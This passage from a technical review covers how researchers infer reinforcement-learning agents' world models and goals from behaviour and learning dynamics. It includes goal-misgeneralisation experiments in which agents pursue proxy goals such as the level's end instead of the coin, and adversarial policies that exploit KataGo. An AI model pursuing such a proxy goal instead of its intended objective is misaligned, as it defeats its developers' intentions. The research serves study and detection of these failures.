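If the mouse chooses its opening move at random, the tester looks for the k at which "up" becomes more likely than "down". This method works only if the failure rate is below one half. A mouse that chose its opening move by a fair coin toss for every k and then played perfectly would succeed exactly half the time. That is always at least half the best achievable chance, but the tester would learn nothing from the mouse's choices.

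The estimates are also weaker. With N attempts, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ).

For the slippery cell, with 20 attempts and δ = 0.2, this gives 0.23. The original theorem gives 0.12 for an agent that doesn't randomise. Using the same numbers, Cifuentes finds that the last k at which "down" is at least as likely as "up" could be 5, 6 or 7, which gives an estimate between 0.25 and 0.35.

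The result for hidden states is more surprising, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. A mouse in complete darkness can still achieve these goals because they have no deadline. If it moves at random for long enough, it will repeatedly step right from the slippery cell. As Cifuentes points out, the goals require no skilled movement, only a judgement at the start about which event is more likely. The theorem might be false if the agent were penalised for taking too long.

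The mouse might not know when it had succeeded, since the goals refer to true states that it can't see. If the tester phrased the goals in terms of what the mouse observes, and everything looked the same, the mouse could be optimal without knowing anything about the floor. Nayebi takes this more natural approach to hidden states and gets a different kind of result. Good performance doesn't generally reveal the transition probabilities, because two environments with different hidden workings can look identical to the agent. But good performance does require the agent's memory to distinguish between histories that predict clearly different observations, provided that the tests depend on the difference.

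Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough. The tester can have the mouse choose between betting that it will slide r times in a row and betting that it will not slide m times in a row. At P = 0.35, a perfect agent would rather bet on two attempts without a slide (42%) than on one slide (35%), so the tester learns that (1 − P)² ≥ P, and therefore P ≤ 0.382. The agent would also rather bet on one slide than on three attempts without one (27%), so P ≥ 0.318. These two choices narrow P to a range of 0.064. With more questions of this kind, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to log n / n, which is faster than the original bound.

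### Carrying a model and using one

The theorem shows that the policy carries enough information for somebody else to reconstruct the transition probabilities. The word "contain" in the original title suggests more than the theorem proves, something like a map stored inside the network that the agent consults when it plans.

The mouse could pass the test for the slippery cell with a list of 21 stored answers: "down" for k from 0 to 6 and "up" for k from 7 to 20. It could then wander at random until it had made its 20 attempts. The tester would recover 0.35, even though the mouse had never simulated a slide or compared two plans. Nor does 0.35 have to appear anywhere in the network. The network only has to choose up or down for each goal, and the tester derives the probability by combining those choices across many goals. As with Block's conversation machine, correct responses don't reveal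 the processing that produced them.

The paper explicitly claims only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model in a particular way, such as for planning. It appeared in the conference proceedings under another title, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025). "Need" is accurate if it means that no agent could perform this well without the information, but misleading if it suggests that the agent has to plan. Finding out whether a network plans requires evidence from its activations, gathered for example with the probes and interventions that researchers have used on game-playing agents.

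The test can also miss knowledge that an agent has. An agent with an accurate model might plan badly and choose the wrong bets, and the tester would then recover a poor model or none. Reading the activations might work better in that case. Alternatively, the tester could assume that the agent chooses well given its own beliefs about its environment. The same procedure then recovers those beliefs, true or false, but the tester has to assume from the start that the agent has a model and acts on it.

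Few trained agents can be tested this way. The cheese-seeking mouse has no input for a goal, so a tester cannot offer it a bet, and retraining it on each bet would produce a different agent every time. Some recent agents accept goals written in the temporal logic that the theorem uses, and the paper suggests trying the method on them. But in that logic, writing the original bet on 20 attempts means listing every possible order of slides and non-slides, which takes 2²⁰ (1,048,576) chains. The simpler bets need only two chains each. Even so, a tester would need an agent that reliably handles long chains it did not see in training, in an environment with a known and manageable list of states. A robot in a kitchen or a language model browsing the web is far from meeting these conditions.

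### Choices in a changed environment

People often want to know an agent's world model so they can predict what it will do when the world changes, and this line of work began with that problem. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a single decision after somebody has changed the environment, for example by fixing or shifting a variable's value. If the agent's decisions are optimal under every mixture of such changes, a tester can almost always recover a causal model of the variables that affect the outcome, including which of them cause which. The tester again looks for a switch, varying the proportions of different changes to find the mixture at which the preferred decision flips. If the agent has a little regret, the recovered model is approximate. However, the theorem excludes tasks in which the agent's action changes the environment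 in a way that matters to the outcome, so it doesn't cover the gridworld.

Coping with changed environments requires more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose two features of the environment always vary together because one causes the other. An agent can pursue any goal in that environment without knowing which feature is the cause, but it needs to know once somebody takes control of one of them.

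Testers have usually watched an agent in only one or a few environments. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out what can be predicted from such observations. They assume that the agent uses a causal model of the world to pick the decision with the highest expected utility. They also assume that the model is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the results of every decision in the environment where the tester watched the agent. The tester sees those results too, including the utility.

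Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, and tries to maximise recoveries.

| Patients | Share of all patients | Recover with A | Recover with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure controlled | 40% | 1 in 2 | All |
| Blood pressure not controlled | 60% | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 |

Now suppose that every patient also takes a drug that controls blood pressure. The AI may not choose B, even though B worked better for patients whose blood pressure was already controlled. Those patients may differ from the rest in other ways, such as general fitness, so we can't tell from the data how the other 60% would respond with their blood pressure controlled. Perhaps they would all recover with B and none with A, or the other way round.

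The 40% give B an advantage of 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. The other 60% could add or subtract up to 0.6, so the AI may believe that B's advantage is anything from −0.4 to 0.8. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that imply different best treatments but both match the data perfectly, so the tester can't tell which one the AI has. In one, B cures 80% of patients and A cures 20%. In the other, B cures 40% and A cures 80%.

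The tester could rule A out if the recovery rates in the first row stayed the same but more than two thirds of patients already had controlled blood pressure, because B's advantage among those patients would outweigh any advantage A could have among the rest. Watching the AI in several environments also narrows the range. But if the tester knows only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, they can't rule out any decision, whatever they have observed.

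The tester can loosen the assumptions, but the conclusions are then weaker. The table gives the lowest advantage that the AI might attribute to each treatment over the other. The tester can rule out a treatment only if the other treatment's figure is above zero.

| What the tester assumes | B over A, at least | A over B, at least |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's model fits the data exactly, and the drug controls everyone's blood pressure | −0.4 | −0.8 |
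| The same, but the AI's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 in total | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI pursues its own idea of recovery, which is met in at least 90% of true recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The AI's own idea of recovery may be unrelated to the real one | −1 | −1 |

Behaviour cannot reveal some beliefs, even in the original environment. One common definition of fairness asks whether a person would have fared equally well under the same decision if they had belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour is compatible with an AI that believes its decisions are fair in this sense, so a tester can never conclude from behaviour alone that it believes they are unfair. This is because the definition compares a person's actual outcome with the outcome they would have had in another group, and nobody observes both. Nayebi finds the same limit in the theory of world-model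 recovery, where even exact transition probabilities don't determine what another action would have led to on a particular occasion.

Like the results on recovering a reward from several environments, these bounds assume that the agent will still choose well by its own model after the change. They also assume that it knows what has changed. The last row of the table is the most troubling for goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's behaviour in one environment places no limit on what it might choose in another unless the tester knows something about how the agent's real objective relates to the outcome they measured.

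## Behavioural tests that change the situation

A tester can often find out what an agent would do in a different environment by building that environment and running the agent in it. The most useful environments are those in which rival explanations of the agent predict different actions.

In *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue that AI agents need this kind of testing as much as people and animals do. They recommend studying the agent in its environment, because behaviour arises from the interaction of the two. They want testers to ask when an agent does something and how its actions change with the conditions, as well as how often it succeeds. They imagine two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by persuasion and the other by threats, a difference that shows up in a record of the conversation but not in the discount.

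In robot control, Seyde and colleagues restricted a controller to full on or full off, and it matched conventional controllers on standard benchmarks, although such abrupt commands can damage a real robot. Raffin and colleagues compared learned walking policies with simple oscillators that ignore the robot's sensors. The oscillators were competitive on the usual benchmarks and kept working when the sensors became noisy, while the learned policies got much worse. If changing an input changes an agent's actions, as it did here, the agent's algorithm must depend on that input. Unchanged actions are weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the tester may not have tried the change that matters. Cherep and colleagues take a similar warning from research on animals, that failing to detect a capacity doesn't prove it is absent.

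Even without changing the environment, a tester can learn more from a record of actions than from a score. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) developed a vocabulary of 10 actions, 46 sub-actions and 120 finer categories for labelling what language-model agents do, and applied it to 100 recorded runs of each of three agents. Of the two agents that repair software, one had 29.5% of its labels under "executing" and 15.7% under "reasoning", and the other had 17.3% and 24.0%. Such profiles can help a developer find where runs go wrong, but they are weak evidence about the agents' algorithms, because the labels describe what the agents wrote and did, and the two agents may have had different problems to solve.

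### Moving the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the first systematic experiments on goal misgeneralisation. One used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still dodged the enemies but generally ran past the coin to the end. It picked up the coin somewhat more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have by accident, so the coin may have had a little influence on its behaviour.

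Moving the coin rules out the explanation that the agent is pursuing it, but leaves several others. The agent might be heading right or heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these two by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right.

The same agent had a critic, which estimates future return and guides changes to the policy during training. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would therefore have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. In this case, the behavioural test was a better guide to what the agent would do than the critic's internal estimates.

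Two other experiments followed the same plan. In one, a mouse trained in a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner still went to that corner after the cheese was moved. In the other, a mouse had to collect keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening the chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was useful. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the mouse went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. An agent that valued keys for their own sake would do this, but so might one that had never learned when to stop collecting. The mouse also occasionally tried to reach the pictures of keys in the on-screen inventory, which fits the first explanation better.

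Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal way to tell a wrong goal from a loss of ability. It compares how probable the agent's moves are if it is pursuing some goal with how probable they are under a fixed policy with no goal. They tested the method in a small gridworld, treating every accessible square as a possible goal. For an agent that reliably walked to where its target used to be, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was pursuing a goal. For an agent that had memorised one route and got stuck after starting elsewhere, the probability was about 0.07. The method needs a list of candidate goals and a judgement of how likely each one is, assumptions of a kind that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable. It also quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

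A small change to training can prevent the failure. When 2% of the CoinRun training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent missed the coin far less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. In the maze, however, Langosco and colleagues had to make the region where the cheese could appear quite large before the mouse stopped using the corner as a guide.

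### Choosing between two objects

Some tests offer a choice in which neither option is a mistake. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, even though nothing in training had made colour matter more than shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same result in simpler 5-by-5 mazes with no dead ends. It also points out that an agent moving at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out. A tester therefore needs to measure how capably the agent gets there as well as which object it reaches.

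Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used this kind of choice in a much larger experiment. They trained 298 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, some in two stages with a different object in each. They then offered every agent 276 pairs of objects, 100 times per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. No agent had received a reward for choosing consistently between such pairs. Even so, when the researchers gave each object a score based on three quarters of an agent's pairs, the scores predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

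Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour did, the opposite of what happened with the yellow gem, so a tester can't assume that either feature will have more influence.

Goals from the first stage of training often survived the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training on an object raises those values until the object is worth a fixed amount. Suppose this amount is 1, every feature starts at zero, and all features are equally easy to learn. An agent then trains on a red cross, followed by a red plus:

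| | Red | Cross | Plus | Value of red cross | Value of red plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After the red plus | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 |

Because red already had some value, training on the red plus in the second stage added little to the value of the plus shape. The agent would therefore prefer the red cross to the red plus, even though it had trained on the red plus more recently. An evaluator who tested it only on its latest task would miss this preference.

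In the full model, some features can be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. It uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two. Training history can therefore help researchers choose between explanations that fit an agent's behaviour on its current task equally well. But a version that left out the order of the stages predicted nearly as well, even though the experiments showed strong effects of order when two goals shared a feature, so the model probably doesn't capture those effects properly. The study also used only one kind of network, in mazes, with a single training run for each sequence of goals. The scores summarise the agents' choices, so they don't show that the networks compute a value for each object.

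### Letting an adversary choose the levels

Langosco and colleagues knew which object to move, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues wanted a method that would work when nobody has guessed in advance which wrong goal the agent might learn. They therefore trained the agent on levels chosen by an adversary, which looks for levels where the agent's regret is highest.

Ordinary training maximises average return over a fixed mix of levels, but in practice it stops short of the maximum. Suppose it stops within ε of the best average, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If levels that separate the two goals make up no more than ε of the mix, a policy that always pursues the wrong goal can still be within this margin, because it loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest. In the open grid, the corner policy had a regret of only 0.006 when the environment placed the cheese at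 random in 1% of episodes. The theorem shows only that training could stop at such a policy.

An adversary can put the cheese one cell to the right of the mouse every time. Going straight to the cheese gives a return of 1 and the corner policy gets 0, so the corner policy's regret is 1, however rare this placement was in the original mix of levels. Since the agent can see the whole level, some policy has zero regret on every level. If training brings the agent's regret within ε of zero against the strongest possible adversary, its regret is at most ε on any mix of levels the adversary could have chosen.

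Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea on three maze tasks: cheese in the corner, keys and chests, and cheese that usually lies on a dish. The share of levels that separated the goals ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They compared three methods:

- Domain randomisation draws new levels from the fixed mix.
- Prioritised level replay keeps a store of the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on those.
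- ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to the stored levels. In the main experiments, no edit could turn a level that didn't separate the goals into one that did.

Agents trained with domain randomisation pursued the wrong goal until the two goals were separated in about 10% of levels in the corner and keys tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. CoinRun needed no more than 2%, so developers cannot rely on a standard percentage. All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner task at 1%, and some succeeded at much lower percentages. ACCEL with an exact calculation of the highest possible return did best, succeeding in all three tasks at every percentage above zero.

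The corner-seeking goal survived when separating levels were absent from the training mix or too rare for the adversary to find. Even with 0% separating levels, ACCEL could succeed if its edits could move the cheese out of the corner. The goal could also survive in part. When the researchers moved the cheese around one maze and kept the mouse's starting point fixed, some agents reached it in some places and not others. The share of successes grew with better training methods and with more separating levels in the mix. "Wants cheese" and "wants the corner" both describe such an agent poorly, but a tester who tried only a few positions could easily have settled on either.

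Regret is also hard to measure. Outside a toy problem, nobody knows the best achievable return, so the practical version of the method estimated it as the highest return the agent had obtained on each level. If the agent has never done well on a level, this estimate is too low and the level appears to have little regret. That happened in the keys task, where the separating levels had few chests and an agent was unlikely to get a high return by chance. ACCEL with this estimate did worse there than domain randomisation.

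The method assumes that the developer can train the agent in the separating levels the adversary finds, and that the reward is correct there. If the reward is wrong in rare situations, an adversary that searches for high regret could train the agent to pursue the mistake.

### Opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

In a two-player game, the tester can train an opponent to search for the agent's weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Their opponent started from a random network and repeatedly played fixed copies of KataGo, beginning with weaker versions. It learned only from its own moves. When looking ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so the researchers needed to query that network, but they never used its weights.

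The first opponent was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without lookahead. It led KataGo to pass too early. The game ended once both sides had passed, and the scoring rules gave KataGo no credit for an area that still contained a few of the opponent's stones. Human players would normally agree to remove such stones before counting, so these losses result partly from a scoring convention, although KataGo had trained under those rules.

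Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and trained another opponent. This one won with a completely different strategy, leading KataGo into positions where it lost a large ring-shaped group of stones. KataGo's developer later trained it on positions from such attacks, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes new opponents that still won by capturing rings of other shapes.

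| Version of KataGo | Positions examined per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original, against the passing trick | No lookahead | 99.9% |
| With the passing defence, against the ring attack | No lookahead | 100% |
| With the passing defence, against the ring attack | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Original, against the ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| Trained against attacks, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
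| Trained against attacks, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

These opponents are bad at Go. The two from the original study lose to human amateurs, and a person can easily handle the ring positions in the later study. KataGo, which beats professionals, is the stronger player. Its losses show that it doesn't reliably recognise when a group of stones is in danger, even though nearly all its other play suggests that it does.

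It is much less clear what KataGo has learned instead, because the losses fit at least three explanations. It may have a sense of danger that works for ordinary groups but fails for rings. It may recognise the danger once it examines the right moves, but not examine them in time. Or it may have many separate rules of thumb for different shapes. KataGo probably has some concept of capture, since a program without one could hardly beat professionals. Wang and colleagues also found that human experts could learn to carry out the attack, and that it worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. This transfer suggests that the weakness comes from something the programs share, perhaps the way they train by playing against themselves, rather than from an accident in one set of weights.

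The later attacks won less often, so training against earlier ones probably helped. But someone who tested the new versions only with old attacks might have thought the weakness was gone. A successful attack gives a lower limit on how badly an opponent can exploit the program, but a failed search gives no upper limit, because a longer or different search might have succeeded.

### Giving the network something new to learn

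A tester can also change the task and watch how a network learns the new one. Vafa and colleagues call their version an inductive-bias probe. It measures a network's inductive bias, which is its tendency to learn some rules rather than others when several fit the data. A network that has learned to track certain facts about the world should tend to learn rules that depend on those facts.

Their simplest example is a counter that moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1. The network first learns to predict the next move in sequences of "left", "right" and "stay". The probe then works as follows:

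1. The tester chooses the states that the network is supposed to be tracking, which here are the five positions.
2. The tester assigns each position a 0 or a 1 at random.
3. The tester labels a small set of sequences with the number assigned to their final position, and trains a copy of the network on them.
4. The copy labels some new sequences.
5. The tester repeats this many times with new random assignments, starting from the original network each time.
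6. The tester compares the labels for pairs of sequences. "Right, right" and "right, stay, right" both end at position 3, so they should always get the same label. Sequences that end at different positions should often get different ones.

Both comparisons in the last step are necessary because a network that labelled everything 1 would score perfectly on pairs with the same final position. The tester doesn't need to know how the network might encode a position, which is an advantage over reading its activations.

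Vafa and colleagues ran this test on several kinds of network, including transformers, which most language models use, and LSTMs, an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time. They also tested networks on the board game Othello, where the state is the whole board. The table compares networks that first learned to predict moves with networks that learned the new task from scratch. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

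| Network and task | Same label for the same state: from scratch / trained on moves | Different labels for different states: from scratch / trained on moves |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, five positions | 0.46 / 0.78 | 0.72 / 0.92 |
| Transformer, five positions | 0.27 / 0.48 | 0.74 / 0.68 |
| Transformer, Othello | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.84 / 0.62 |

Every network's top prediction was a legal move 100% of the time on the line and about 90% of the time in Othello. But learning to predict Othello moves didn't make the transformer better at treating identical boards alike, and it made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart.

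When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but produced a board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. In the labelling test too, networks were more likely to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. This pattern suggests that the networks had learned enough about the board to predict legal moves and tended to make little use of other information about it. Networks with better scores also tended to be better at learning new tasks about the board, such as predicting which player had more pieces.

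For the planetary orbits, the states were the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues trained copies of the network on 100 small datasets, each based on a different function of these quantities. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. This fits the earlier result that the network never learned a consistent force law.

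Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and argued that the extra training had damaged the very knowledge it was meant to measure. They left the original network's weights unchanged and trained a linear probe to read the force from its activations. On orbits outside the training range, the probe's readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw inputs. After further training of the kind Vafa and colleagues used, the network's own predictions had a correlation of only 0.05. Information about speed and distance had weakened, while information about mass remained. This may be partly because every star in the extra training set had the same mass.

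Further training can also make a network look better than it was. Internò and colleagues' networks predicted a simulated supernova explosion poorly, and linear probes recovered its energy with a correlation of only about 0.2. Further training raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably by teaching the networks something new.

These results weaken any claim that the orbit network contained nothing like the force. They don't show that it used the force to predict orbits, since a probe may extract information that the network doesn't use. Vafa and colleagues' main finding, about how the network handles a new task, still holds.

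In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure in the network's design. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn which bins were close together. It learned this only roughly, so a circular orbit became a blurred cloud. Liu and colleagues gave new transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and varied how many past positions each received. They then used linear probes to look for information about the force on the planet and the shape of its elliptical orbit.

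| Positions the network can see | How well a probe recovers the force (R²) | How well a probe recovers the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the shorter context encoded Newton's force more precisely, while the one with the longer context encoded the ellipse in Kepler's description of orbits more precisely and made more accurate predictions. A tester who chose the best predictor would therefore have chosen the network that encoded Newton's force less precisely.

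Every behavioural test depends on somebody thinking of a situation in which the explanations predict different behaviour, or on a search that finds one. For these two networks, a sudden push to the planet would probably work. Two positions recorded after the push would be enough to work out the new orbit, but a network that fits an ellipse to the last hundred positions would mix the old orbit with the new one. A tester who had never considered that the network might be fitting ellipses would have little reason to try a push.

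## How the regret landscape measures the complexity of a solution

A researcher who has an agent's weights can change them slightly, keep the environment fixed, and measure how much the agent's regret rises. The more of these changes that make the agent worse, the more precisely training had to set the weights to reach this solution. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models, uses this precision to measure the solution's complexity. It also predicts when a learner will end up with a simple solution instead of a better one.

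### Two losses with one parameter

The theory began in supervised learning, where the counterpart of regret is the loss, a measure of a model's error. Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and loss w². The loss stays below a tolerance ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, a range of width 2ε^(1/2). If the loss is w⁴ instead, the range has width 2ε^(1/4).

| Tolerance ε | Width of the low-loss range for w² | Width for w⁴ |
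|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.063 |

Each time the tolerance becomes 100 times stricter, the range for w² shrinks by a factor of 10 and the range for w⁴ by a factor of only 3.2. The exponents, 1/2 and 1/4, are the local learning coefficients (LLCs) of the two solutions. A lower coefficient means a simpler solution, because specifying it more exactly takes less information. Halving the tolerance requires half a bit of extra precision for w² and a quarter of a bit for w⁴.

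With more parameters, the width becomes a volume. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC of a solution w* as the number λ for which

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

as ε shrinks towards zero. V(ε) is the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*, c is a constant, and m is a whole number. When m is 1, the logarithm drops out and the volume is proportional to ε^λ, as in the two examples.

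In classical statistics, the loss near a minimum rises quadratically in every direction. A model with d parameters then has λ = d/2 at every minimum, so the number of parameters is a sensible measure of complexity. This requires the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the model's output probabilities change when the parameters change slightly, to be invertible. In a neural network, some changes to the weights have no effect on the output, so the matrix isn't invertible and statisticians call the model singular.

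The two-weight network from the first section, whose output is u × v, is a small example. If the correct output is 1, its loss is (uv − 1)². The loss is zero along the curve uv = 1 and rises only when the weights move off it, so λ is 1/2, whereas half the parameter count is 1. For the gridworld network, half the parameter count is 98,722, but Elliott and colleagues report average LLC estimates between about 28 and 330, depending on the phase.

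The LLC is 1/2 at u = v = 1 and also at u = 10, v = 0.1. Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, reversible change of variables doesn't change the LLC if it leaves the loss the same. Rescaling a network therefore can't make it look more complex, which is an advantage over some older measures of how flat a minimum is. But the second setting learned about fifty times as fast as the first, a difference the LLC doesn't capture.

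### When a simpler policy outweighs a better one

A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all settings of the weights, and this distribution, called the posterior, changes as data accumulate. Suppose that after n observations the posterior density at each setting w is proportional to exp(−nG(w)), where G is the regret.

To find the total weight near a solution with regret G₀, note that settings whose regret exceeds G₀ by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing. The other settings fill a volume of roughly (1/n)^λ, and each has a weight of about exp(−nG₀). The total is therefore about exp(−nG₀) × n^(−λ). For a regret of w², for example, the exact total is √(π/n), which is proportional to n^(−1/2). The negative logarithm of the total is the free energy:

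F ≈ nG₀ + λ log n.

The region with the lowest free energy holds the most probability. When n is small, the complexity term can determine which region that is. But the regret term grows with n and the complexity term only with log n, so lower regret eventually outweighs greater complexity.

Let the corner policy's regret exceed the cheese policy's by ΔG, and let the cheese policy's coefficient exceed the corner policy's by Δλ. The difference in free energy, corner minus cheese, is nΔG − Δλ log n. It is zero at a critical sample size n*, where

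n*/log n* = Δλ/ΔG.

With Δλ = 200 and ΔG = 0.3, the ratio is 667 and n* is about 5,800.

| n | Free energy of corner minus cheese | Region with more probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1,082 | Corner, by about 10^470 to 1 |
| 5,500 | −73 | Corner, by about 10^31 to 1 |
| 6,000 | +60 | Cheese, by about 10^26 to 1 |
| 10,000 | +1,158 | Cheese, by about 10^503 to 1 |

The odds reverse almost completely between 5,500 and 6,000 observations. Because the change is so abrupt, the theory describes learning as a series of phase transitions rather than steady improvement.

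The critical size also depends on how often training separates the two goals. When the cheese is placed randomly in only 1% of episodes, ΔG falls to 0.006, and n* would rise to about 430,000 if Δλ were still 200. When the cheese is always in the corner, ΔG is zero and n* is infinite, so a Bayesian learner would favour the solution with the lower coefficient however much data it had. Elliott and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralisation is arguably a case of this trade-off.

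The formula leaves out smaller terms, including the effect of the prior (the distribution the learner starts with). These terms hardly matter when n is very large, but n* may not be large enough to ignore them. Elliott and colleagues point out that a different prior can delay a transition or remove it.

### From labels to rewards

In supervised learning, the model assigns a probability to each correct answer, and Bayes' rule combines these into a posterior. An agent has rewards instead of correct answers, so Elliott and colleagues use a rule from control theory that makes probability proportional to exp(−cost), with regret as the cost.

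A labelled photograph stays the same whichever network is learning from it, whereas an episode depends on the policy that produced it, which is often an earlier version of the agent. Elliott and colleagues correct for this by importance sampling. They estimate the regret at w from n episodes as

G_n(w) = (1/n) Σ [q_w(τ_i) / q_i(τ_i)] × g(τ_i).

Here τ_i is the i-th episode, and g(τ_i) is the gap between its return and the best expected return from its starting state. The fraction is the episode's probability under the policy at w divided by its probability under the policy that produced it.

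The coin-flip policy has a 1/8 chance of moving left three times and reaching the cheese. A policy that always moves left is certain to do so, so when researchers use this episode to estimate the always-left policy's regret, they give it a weight of 8, the ratio of the two probabilities. They give no weight to any episode with an upward move. The environment's probabilities cancel out of the ratio, so researchers need to know only how likely each policy was to choose each action. On average, the estimate equals the true regret.

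With these definitions, Elliott and colleagues prove that the free energy formula also holds for reinforcement learning, but only under the strong assumption that no episode the agent could experience returns more than the best expected return from its starting state. Every g is then zero or positive, and an optimal policy has an estimated regret of exactly zero in any sample of episodes.

An earlier version of the paper assumed only that optimal policies almost always receive the optimal return. Edmund Lau found an error in this, and Elliott and colleagues corrected it. The two assumptions differ when an agent chooses between a safe action that always returns 1 and a gamble that returns 2 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The optimal policy takes the safe action and always gets 1, which satisfies the earlier assumption, but a lucky gamble returns 2, which violates the corrected one.

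The ordinary gridworld meets the new condition because nothing in it happens by chance after the start. The gridworld with the slippery floor doesn't meet it, because a lucky mouse can get more than the best expected return. If the cheese is two cells to the right of the slippery cell, the best expected return is 0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 0.98 = 0.987, but a mouse that slides gets 1. The condition excludes most environments in which luck affects the return, and Elliott and colleagues expect that going much further will take new techniques.

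The theorem also requires the policy to be an analytic function of the weights, which rules out ReLU networks because of their kinks. Elliott and colleagues used a ReLU network, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover their experiments.

### Estimating the coefficient

Mathematicians have worked out exact learning coefficients for only a few kinds of network. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) reports that broadly applicable formulas are largely unknown even for networks with three layers. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm for models with two parameters, but researchers have to estimate the coefficient for a network with 197,444 parameters.

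Lau and colleagues do this by sampling settings near w*, with probability proportional to exp(−nβG(w)), and averaging the rise in loss or regret:

estimated λ = nβ × (average G(w) − G(w*)).

The researcher chooses the number nβ, which controls how strongly the sampling favours low regret. For a regret of w², the average rise is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying it by nβ gives an estimate of 1/2. For w⁴, the average rise is 1/(4nβ), so the estimate is 1/4.

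Nobody can draw such samples directly from the weights of a large network. The usual substitute is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which resembles training with added noise:

1. Start at the trained weights, w*.
2. Run the current network on a batch of levels and estimate which direction in weight space lowers regret.
3. Move the weights slightly in that direction and slightly back towards w*, then add random noise to all of them.
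4. Record the regret and return to step 2, thousands of times.
5. Discard the early records, average the rise in regret over the rest, and multiply by nβ.

The pull back towards w* keeps the sampler from drifting to a different solution. Elliott and colleagues ran five chains of 6,000 steps for each snapshot of the network, with 4,800 levels per step and nβ = 1,000. Each snapshot took about five hours on a graphics processor.

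The best evidence that the estimator works comes from deep linear networks, which only multiply their inputs by a series of weight matrices. Their exact coefficients are known. Lau and colleagues randomly generated more than 500 of these networks, with up to 100 million parameters, and the estimates closely matched the exact values. The agreement was just as good when they first trained the network and estimated the coefficient at the solution it found. Ordinary networks cannot be checked this way when nobody knows their true coefficients.

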